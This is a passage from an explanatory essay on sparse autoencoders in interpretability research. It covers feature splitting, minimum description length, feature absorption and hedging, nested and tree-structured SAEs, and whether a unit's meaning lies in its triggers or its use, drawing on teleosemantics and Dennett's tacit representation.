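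The theorem doesn't show that real networks meet its conditions. Peng and colleagues therefore tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. If indivisible features exist, small SAEs should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should learn those same features plus rarer ones. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, and about 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.

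The theory also predicts that broad latents lost through splitting will eventually return. This happened with a latent for the initial letter "a". As the dictionary grew, the SAEs represented the letter less well at first, then better again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. At least some splitting therefore seems to result from allowing too few latents to be active at once. The largest dictionary for one of the models also contained latents for whole hierarchies of concepts, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

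This weakens the third premise of the granularity argument. An analyst doesn't have to choose between "food" and "potatoes" if one dictionary contains both and larger dictionaries keep them. But the similarity threshold of 0.7, which Leask and colleagues also used for GPT-2, corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two "matching" directions can differ quite a lot. When one feature only occurs together with a broader one, the theory doesn't fix their directions uniquely either, since part of the "food" direction can move into the "potatoes" direction without changing when either latent fires. And the dictionaries were still gaining rarer features at the largest size, so the experiments don't show at what size new features would stop appearing.

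Splitting does seem to end in a simpler setting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the search for ever finer features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It reports a test on small networks that had to judge whether groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a task that limits the number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty the count kept growing at every dictionary size tested. So it seems that both too much and too little pressure towards sparsity can cause unwanted splits. Nobody knows the correct number of features for a language model, so analysts can't use it to set the penalty.

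### Choosing a grain by description length

Perhaps the best reply to the granularity argument is that something other than meaning can determine how finely to split units. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose using the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, with some error tolerated. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, along with the decoder the friend needs to turn this list back into activations.

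If a strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, naming one latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and the description of a token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every name, so it only pays if it reduces the number of active latents enough. This already puts some pressure against splitting, but it isn't enough to rule out one latent per data point.

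For example, suppose a layer has 768 activations and each number takes 8 bits. A latent's direction then takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, stored once for the whole dataset. The L0 values below are invented, and we assume all three dictionaries are equally accurate.

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits per token without dictionary | With dictionary, a billion tokens | With dictionary, a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
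| Small (1,024 latents) | 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,806 |
| Large (131,072 latents) | 50 | 1,250 | 1,251 | 2,018 |
| One latent per token | 1 | 38 or 28 | 6,182 | 6,172 |

("A billion" and "a million" here stand for $2^{30}$ and $2^{20}$, so a name in the last row takes 30 or 20 bits.)

If the dictionary's size isn't counted, the Funes solution is easily the best. If it is counted, the Funes solution is slightly worse than sending the 768 activations directly, because it amounts to sending each of them once and adding a label. Counting the dictionary is therefore mainly what rules out this absurd extreme. It also makes the best grain depend on the amount of data. For the same network, the large dictionary is better with a billion tokens, the small one is better with a million, and the two are equal at about 1.5 million.

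Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their example because, with enough data, it adds a negligible number of bits per token. This holds only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the dataset. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, they get 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activations directly at 7 bits each. For the extreme case, they assign a latent to every possible sequence of 128 tokens and report 13,993 bits. Their formula actually gives about 2,006, because the 7 bits for the latent's strength should be added to the 1,999 bits that identify it, and they multiplied them. The corrected figure is lower than for sending the activations directly. It is still higher than for the SAE, but only because the dictionary includes a vast number of sequences that nobody will ever write.

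Their experiment on handwritten digits is more persuasive. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs with more latents tended to memorise whole digits, and less sparse ones with fewer latents learned small fragments of them. Strokes are a sensible level of detail for handwriting, and the researchers did not have to specify it in advance.

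Description length also gives a rule for when to add a combined latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" each apply to 10 percent of inputs. If they're independent, they coincide on 1 percent. If we count only the bits needed to encode whether each latent is on, two latents take 0.94 bits per input, while three latents for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square" take 0.95. The combined latent lowers L0 but makes the description slightly longer. If the properties coincide on 8 percent of inputs instead, the three latents take only 0.69 bits, so the combined latent is worth adding. This matches the intuition that frequent combinations should have their own names. But how often squares are blue depends on the dataset, so a different dataset could reverse the answer for the same network.

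The choice of code also matters. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the concepts "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE would tend to learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals, because then only one of them is active at a time. It is always shorter to encode first whether something is an animal and then, only if it is, whether it is a bird. This code also keeps the general concept "animal", which the ordinary SAE loses.

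Fel and colleagues changed the code in another way for the vision model DINOv3. In their scheme, naming a block gives access to all its directions, and the dictionary counts toward the description length. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, with smaller blocks doing better as the dictionary grew. They set the allowed error by checking how much distortion the model's tasks could withstand, and blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at both error levels they tried. The advantage of blocks therefore seems fairly robust, but an analyst who considered only single directions would not have found it.

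A short description also isn't always one that people can understand. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure, the total information in the SAE and the data, but dropped it because it didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than much sparser ones.

An analyst can decide how finely to split units in a principled way by fixing the dataset, the coding scheme and the tolerated error in advance, then choosing the split that gives the shortest description of the activations. However, the network may not compute with the units this produces. If nearly all the squares in a dataset were blue, the shortest description would probably include a "blue square" latent, even if the network's later layers used colour and shape separately.

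## How sparsity merges concepts and leaves gaps in them

The sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent even when colour and shape are independent. If each input has exactly one of Smith's three colours and exactly one of the three shapes, always at full strength, then six separate latents and nine composed ones both reconstruct every input exactly. The dictionary of separate latents has an L0 of 2 and the composed one has an L0 of 1, so the penalty favours the composed one.

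If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, a blue square has a sparsity penalty of 2λ in the first dictionary. In the second, its direction is the sum of "blue" and "square", which has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ, or 29 percent less. Some SAEs fix the number of active latents in advance instead of penalising their strength. In those, representing the blue square with one latent instead of two frees the other to represent something else.

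A dictionary can represent $n$ colours and $m$ shapes with $n + m$ separate latents and an L0 of 2, or with $nm$ composed latents, one for each combination, and an L0 of 1. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 separate latents or 100 composed ones, and adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A dictionary without room for every combination can still include the most common ones. A latent for a combination that appears on 2 percent of inputs lowers average L0 by 0.02, but the same latent could instead represent a feature that the dictionary lacks. Larger dictionaries have more room for both. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) lists composition among several distortions that get worse as dictionaries grow.

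A "blue square" latent would pass most tests of single meaning, since its triggers are coherent and two words describe it. But if later layers use colour and shape separately, the latent combines two causally relevant variables. Composed latents also can't represent combinations absent from the training data. If no blue triangle appeared there, the composed dictionary would have no latent for one, while the six separate latents could still reconstruct it.

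Similarity between latents is a sign of composition. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain "blue", whereas the separate directions for "blue", "square" and "circle" have a similarity of zero. Bussmann and colleagues therefore measure composition by each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. This evidence is indirect, because the network itself may give related features similar directions. The same doubt applies to the meta-SAE's decomposition of "Einstein".

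### The gap at "short"

Sparsity has a different effect when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a network's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{s}$ its direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length one. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and the word "short" activates both.

An SAE can manage with one active latent. It changes the decoder direction of the "short" latent to $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$, so that this latent supplies both parts. It also changes the encoder direction of the general latent to $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$, which silences that latent on "short" and nowhere else:

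$$(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) \cdot \mathbf{g} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) \cdot (\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

| Input | Activations | Active latents before | Active latents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | **g** | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | **g** + **s** | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |

The table omits whatever else the network represents about the other word. The reconstruction stays exact. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs are "short", the change reduces the average number of active latents per input by $p$, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength, the loss falls by $\lambda p$.

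Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss whenever $p$ is above zero. Their proof covers a penalty on the strengths of the latents alone. The loss given earlier also depends on the length of each decoder direction, so absorption lowers it by less, $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda p$ or about $0.59\lambda p$. Moving only part of the way towards $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ also lowers the penalty, so training can reach absorption gradually.

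They confirmed this on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, occur only when a more general feature, present on 25 percent, also occurred. The SAE absorbed the general feature, which cut the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

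Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Varying the strength of the general feature also produced partial absorption. SAEs that fix the number of active latents have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but they absorbed features too, because a latent not needed for one feature can help reconstruct another.

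### Testing for absorption with first letters

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a property whose correct value they knew for every input. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the model's activations. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

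No SAE had latents that matched the probes on average. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with 1 for a perfect detector.) But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent fired on variants of "short" instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

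Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe. This is good evidence that the model relied on a general "starts with S" direction, and that the SAE had moved that direction into the latent for one word.

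Their test for absorption generalises this case. They first found the main latents for each letter, allowing for harmless splits such as one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. They then looked for words on which none of the main latents activated but the probe was right. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent affected the model's answer much more than the rest and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction.

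Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues used the same method and measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with an L0 of 40. The original test probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the concept together. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version of the test that measures partial absorption and covers families of concepts as well as letters.

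An analyst who looks only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly will miss such gaps. For the S latent, those inputs may all start with S, so the label looks right, and the exceptions appear only when someone checks other words that start with S. Such gaps would matter a great deal in a latent meant to detect deception. The "short" latent is also misleading, because its decoder direction includes a property that the network uses for many other words.

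### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that using smaller dictionaries creates a different problem.

Suppose again that a general feature is present on 25 percent of inputs and a specific one on 5 percent, always together with the general one, but the SAE has only one latent for the pair. If the latent's direction is $\mathbf{g}$, it reconstructs the general feature perfectly and omits the specific one, leaving an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the direction towards $\mathbf{s}$ slightly worsens the reconstruction when the general feature occurs alone but improves it when both occur. The best tilt gives $\mathbf{s}$ about a quarter of the weight of $\mathbf{g}$ and lowers the error to 0.038. When the researchers trained a latent on data with these frequencies, it had roughly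 this mixture.

They call this feature hedging. The reconstruction term causes it, and a higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, since the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before. Hedging also occurs when two features are negatively correlated, even if neither implies the other. The latent for one then acquires a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent took over, the old latent's direction should lose that part. This loss was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still exceeded the level expected by chance at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to style-sheet files in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to such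 files.

A strong sparsity penalty can also merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays, though they use the word "absorption" for it. Suppose a text mentions $k$ kinds of fruit, and each kind has a direction made of a shared "fruit" part and a perpendicular part of its own, of length $\alpha$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents for the kinds cost $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, and is cheaper when

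$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For three kinds of fruit and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 synthetic settings tested, the switch occurred within 15 percent of the predicted threshold.

*Feature Hedging* argues that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. If so, no dictionary size avoids both absorption and hedging. Features without their own latent leak into the latents of other features, and features with latents can still absorb one another.

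### Absorption without a hierarchy

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. This drops the assumption, made in the account so far, that a latent was supposed to track "starts with S" and failed. Absorption then means that part of a specific concept falls outside the latent for the general one. Whether the latent has a gap depends on which human concept an analyst compares it with.

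They applied this to 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and almost 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 percent of these latents approximately matched their letter, and most were broader. For example, the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it tracked a B near the start of a token.

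In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. This kind of partial overlap was typical. In 99.99 percent of cases, the absorbing latent and the general one shared some triggers, but neither set contained the other, and about half of the absorbing latents' triggers didn't start with the letter at all. So the latents that SAEs learn often don't fit the description of absorption as a specific concept taking over part of a general one.

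The gaps also depended on how many latents could be active (L0). As L0 rose, the chance that a general latent fired along with a more specific one increased from 41 percent to 91 and then 99 percent. The gaps closed, but at the highest L0 values the general latents became polysemantic. In SAEs that keep only the strongest latents, the general latent had usually responded to the missed word, but other latents had responded more strongly.

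These results make "starts with S, except 'short'" seem like a rough description of another concept rather than a damaged one. They don't overturn the original experiment, because the sets record when latents fire, whereas Chanin and colleagues showed that the model used a "starts with S" direction to answer. A dictionary that obscures this direction leaves out something the model uses, even if its latents track something else.

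### Nested dictionaries and trees

Several research groups have changed the training of SAEs to prevent these distortions. Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents come in a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each made of the first $m$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

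(This omits a small term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.) Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent only to the larger ones. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct that part of the word. Absorption now increases that dictionary's error, by 0.05 in the artificial example, where the general latent doesn't fire on 5 percent of inputs.

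Training Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at an L0 of 40. It also reduced the average number of latents needed for a letter from three to one. Nearest neighbours among the latents were less similar, which suggests less composition. But the share of variance explained dropped from 72 to 70 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

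The researchers also reported large gains on two tests of how well latents isolate a concept. Chanin (2026) later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that an SAE's scores on both tests can get worse the longer it trains, and advised against using them. His audit didn't cover the absorption test, so it doesn't affect the main result.

But the small inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, in which hedging is worst. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving each nested dictionary its own weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel with the right weight. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the result nearly perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, intermediate weights improved several scores, but no single set of weights can always balance every pair of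 features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in different training runs.

Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) attaches a small SAE to every latent of a larger one. If the "dog" latent is active, its small SAE can add one refinement, such as "corgi". On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with little extra computation. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) allows more levels. A latent can fire only when its parent does, but training can reassign unused latents to new parents. On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, slightly more composition and better reconstruction, but many of their latents never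 fired.

These methods differ in how much of the hierarchy the designer supplies. Matryoshka training assumes fairly little, requiring only that some latents be useful without the others. The data determine which concepts come first, and these tend to be general ones because a general concept is at least as common as any of its special cases. The other two designs assume much more. Muchane and colleagues allow one refinement per active latent, so "labradoodle" couldn't count as both a Labrador and a poodle. In a tree, each latent has a single parent, although "short" belongs both among words starting with S and among words for size. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a similar conflict in ordinary SAEs, where the latent for words starting with "tw" ended up under W instead of T. They suggest SAEs in which a latent can have several parents.

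Nested firing isn't good evidence of a hierarchy, either. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times of day and weekdays that also fired weakly on political words. A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when this one did, so it looked like a special case of time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the specific concept's direction, though some pairs in their own trees fail this test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found apparent hierarchies even in synthetic data whose concepts had no parents or children, and attribute these to the geometry of the data and the latents. An SAE that forces latents to fire in a nested pattern will produce that pattern whether or not the network has a corresponding hierarchy.

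### A flaw of the objective or of the goal

These distortions could be flaws of one training objective. In the artificial examples, the true features are known and a dictionary with one latent per feature exists, but the standard loss is lower for a different dictionary. A modified loss can recover the right one, or nearly so. Calling something a gap also presupposes a feature that the latent should have tracked. Bussmann and colleagues take this view, and a tenfold drop in absorption, with a loss of two percentage points of explained variance, strongly supports it.

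A critic of monosemanticity can reply that nobody has the list of true features for a real network. Sparsity was supposed to identify them by selecting, from all accurate dictionaries, the one in which each latent has one meaning. Researchers compared the latents with labels they already had, such as letters, which is how they noticed that sparsity had selected badly. Repairs add an assumption about hierarchy to sparsity, and researchers judge the result by the same labels. Where latents overlap without nesting, there may be no hierarchy to restore.

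The first reading seems right about the proofs. They show that the sparsest dictionary need not have the purest latents, which is no reason to doubt that a network has units with one meaning. But the critic is right that no loss computed from activations alone can confirm that a dictionary has found those units. A "blue square" latent is an SAE error if later layers respond to blue the same way whatever the shape, but it is a unit of the network if they respond only to particular combinations of color and shape.

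## Whether a unit's meaning lies in its triggers or in its use

Deciding between these two verdicts on the "blue square" latent requires looking at what later layers do with it, which fits the view that a unit means whatever later computation uses it for. Analysts usually label latents by their strongest triggers instead, which fits the view that a unit means whatever makes it fire.

An SAE latent's encoder direction corresponds to the account based on triggers, and its decoder direction to the account based on use. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe the encoder direction as reading from the network and the decoder direction as writing to it, and point out that one can be easy to interpret when the other isn't.

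*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two accounts disagree. One unit fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but it makes the model write about war. A label based only on its triggers would be "business competition", while one based only on its effects would be "war". Together, the triggers and effects suggest that the unit promotes "war" where a phrase such as "trade war" or "bidding war" may be coming. Because the two labels describe the input and output of one rule, their disagreement isn't evidence of polysemanticity.

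Smith reports a harder case from a study of how small language models handle relative clauses. To continue "The keys that the man dropped", a model has to remember that "keys" is plural and choose "are" over "is", even though the singular "man" is closer. Several latents seemed to carry the noun's number in this computation. But when Smith looked at their strongest activations across the whole dataset, many of the latents seemed to have a more specific role. He argues that they could still mean just "singular" or "plural" in the circuit he was studying.

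### The argument from context

Smith draws a general lesson by adapting Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use:

1. What a unit means is how the network uses it.
2. A network can use the same unit differently in different contexts.
3. So a unit need not have one meaning that holds in every context.

A bolder version of the argument concludes that no unit has one global meaning. It requires the stronger second premise that every unit's use varies in a way that changes its meaning.

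Philosophical work on representation gives some support to the first premise. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) uses Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Fire reliably causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire because it has no such function. A unit's triggers show at most what information it carries. Williams and colleagues describe a similar condition from the debate over whether language models have beliefs, under which a state that carries information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content.

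Teleological theories, which explain a representation's content by its function, disagree about whether its triggers or its use matters more. Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. *Teleosemantics* holds that the listeners' response fixes what a call means, and that the call is true in the circumstances in which that response would help them survive. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier describes a rival theory by Neander, on which a simple state represents F if its function is to be caused by F. This theory gives triggers a larger role, but counts only the triggers that the state is supposed to have. Under either theory, an analyst cannot determine a unit's meaning from its strongest activations alone.

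Both theories need an account of functions. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, most teleological theories identify a trait's function with the effect that explains why selection favoured it. The function of salivary glands, for example, is to secrete saliva, because that effect explains why animals have them. Training resembles selection in that it strengthens a pattern of weights because of its effect on the network's predictions. This favours the use account, since a direction in an early layer can affect those predictions only through what later layers do with it.

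SAE latents fit this picture less well because they come from the SAE's training, not the network's. A latent therefore means something for the network only to the extent that it matches something the network uses.

The second premise is plausible, but differences in use don't always amount to differences in meaning. Suppose adult monkeys responded to an eagle alarm by looking up, while young ones hid in a bush. Both responses would be appropriate when an eagle is near, so the call would still have one meaning. Similarly, one part of a network might use a "plural" direction to choose "are" over "is", and another to choose "they" over "it". The variable is the same, and both uses are correct when the noun is plural.

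One can also describe a unit's uses as a disjunction, such as promoting "are", "they" or "have" depending on the context. These uses may all serve the single function of marking a noun as plural. An analyst can invent a name for any list of uses, so the proposed function should predict something that wasn't on the list. If the unit marks plurals, turning it up should also make "these" more likely relative to "this". A unit that promoted both "are" after plural nouns and, in recipes, the names of cheeses would support no such prediction, and one could fairly say that it has two meanings.

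Some units could still lack a global meaning. For example, later layers might treat a direction as "this quotation is still open" in prose and as "this variable is a list" in code, using another unit to tell prose from code. A network could save space this way because the two situations rarely coincide. The argument from context is sound for such units and is a good reason to test units in several contexts, but it doesn't show that all units lack a global meaning.

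The meaning of Smith's noun-number latents could be constant or could vary with context. A latent may respond most strongly to plural nouns in one sort of text, while later layers use it as a signal for "plural" wherever it fires. In that case its use is constant and only its strongest triggers are misleading. But other circuits may rely on the more specific information, in which case its meaning does vary. Intervening on the latent in those other contexts could show which is true.

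Even a complete record of uses may leave several candidate meanings. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* says the main objection to teleological theories is that functions are too indeterminate to fix a single content. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, nearly all of which are flies. Its internal state could mean "small dark thing" or "food", and snapping is appropriate on either reading. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always went together in a network's training data, the network's use of a unit might not settle which of the two the unit represents.

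### Comparing input-based and output-based descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions of a unit's triggers predict its effects, and vice versa, using thousands of SAE latents and neurons from four language models. For the input-based descriptions, a language model summarised the texts that activated each unit most strongly. For one output-based description, they multiplied the unit's direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. A language model then summarised the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For another, they increased the unit's activation on random text and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

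The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one with the unit amplified and two with random other units amplified. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

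For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, input-based descriptions passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 and 55 percent for the two output-based types. Input-based descriptions did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they passed 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 and 74 percent for the output-based types. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the input-test score for the Gemma latents to 67 percent, about ten points higher than with input-based evidence alone. Knowing how a latent affects the output can therefore help predict when it fires.

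The gap on the output test isn't very large, and the researchers describe that test as fairly noisy. Their manual comparison of 100 Gemma latents, which covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, better shows how the descriptions differ.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Output-based description is more general | 23% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and they fit together | 23% |
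| No clear relation | 13% |

The second row matches Smith's observation that a unit's triggers can look narrower than its use. The third row includes a latent that fired on political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. Triggers and use were rarely unrelated, but in more than half the cases an analyst who looked only at triggers would have missed something.

The triggers an analyst finds also depend on the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 Gemma latents that had never fired on the reference text and used their output-based descriptions to write prompts. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents from the residual stream but only 9 percent of those from the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, so the latents may rarely fire in ordinary writing. Still, an analyst can interpret a latent's effect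 on the output before anyone has found an input that activates it.

Liu and Deng compared reading and writing without using any text. Let $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model, and let $\mathbf{u}_t$ be the column of the unembedding that gives the token its score as a prediction. Leaving out a normalisation step, they computed

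$$r_i(t) = \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_t, \qquad w_i(t) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

for each latent $i$. Tokens with a high $r_i$ tend to activate the latent, and the latent makes tokens with a high $w_i$ more likely. A latent passed their test if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

On the writing side, an average of 24 percent of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The other three quarters may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. A latent for sarcasm might also fail because sarcasm doesn't favour any particular words.

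The differences between layers are more informative, because they changed little when the researchers moved the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents passed on the reading side, but almost none did after the first third of the network. On the writing side, the share of latents that passed rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. Looking for a pattern in the words an early latent promotes, or in the tokens a late one recognises, would therefore usually fail. In the Gemma models the two sides gave similar results, partly because these models use the same vectors for $\mathbf{e}_t$ and $\mathbf{u}_t$, so how closely reading and writing agree depends partly on the model's design.

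To check that the writing scores predicted real effects, Liu and Deng removed individual latents' contributions from the activations. Removing a latent that had passed the test changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison latents that had failed.

The researchers also found latents that mainly affect attention, which a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text. Each attention head compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from others, and the matches determine how much information it takes from each. Using only the weights, the researchers identified latents that should steer the next layer's queries. At the median, removing one of these changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched comparison latent. For latents that should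 act as keys, the ratio was at least 9.

Liu and Deng point out that such a latent can have a precise role without corresponding to any recognisable token. This makes it more plausible that real networks contain units like the loop counter. It also supports the second premise of the argument from context, since latents typically specialised in only a few heads, and the other heads must either use them differently or largely ignore them.

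### What understands the unit?

Suppose a network recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" unit. We then know where the network stores the result, but not how it recognises the language. If we explain that by saying an earlier unit understands Arabic, we have to explain how that unit does it, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of explaining vision by a little man in the head who watches the images.

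Smith touched on this problem in his 2024 essay and argued it more strongly in a later review of the essay. He was criticising the view that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with an interpretable meaning, would completely describe a network's computation. He now thinks the regress was "likely always fatal" to versions of this view that include monosemanticity, and that he should have given the essay a more confident title. He finds it more defensible to claim that networks mostly compute with directions, without saying what the directions mean, but he remains sceptical of that too.

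The objection works against anyone who offers the catalogue as a full explanation, since a list of meanings doesn't explain how the network computes any of them. But it seems too strong as an objection to the idea that a unit can have a single meaning. The car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, and the units that feed it respond to simpler patterns, and so on down to pixels and weights. The detector can have one meaning without any of these parts understanding cars. On the use account, the regress doesn't start, because the unit means "car" by its role in the network and no further unit has to interpret it.

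If the regress ends in weights, however, a network must be able to do some things without a unit that represents how to do them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this possibility in his 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation". He called information explicit if a system contains a physical structure that stands for it, in a place where it matters, and a mechanism for reading that structure. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. In Spitzer's example, a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

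Tacit representation differs from both. Dennett illustrated it with a pocket calculator, which represents the numbers it receives and the answer it gives. Its circuits work in a way that conforms to arithmetic, so it finds 2 + 2 without looking up a rule. Dennett admitted that his definition of "tacit" was only impressionistic. Spitzer suggests that a tacit representation is whatever structure gives a system a certain ability without the system consulting that structure.

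*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) discusses the 1982 essay alongside Dennett's best-known chess example, which comes from an earlier text. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The prediction was useful, although nothing in the program stated such a goal. Chandler reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's suggestion that a program might prefer to bring out its less valuable pieces first but also prefer aggressive moves. Low-ranking pieces can make few aggressive moves early in the game, so the queen tends to come out instead.

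Smith applies the idea to AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero chooses a move because a long search found that it led to better outcomes on average, the choice is explicit, but the reasons for it may not appear in any one place. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. The example therefore shows that a system can have tacit knowledge, but it is little evidence of how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

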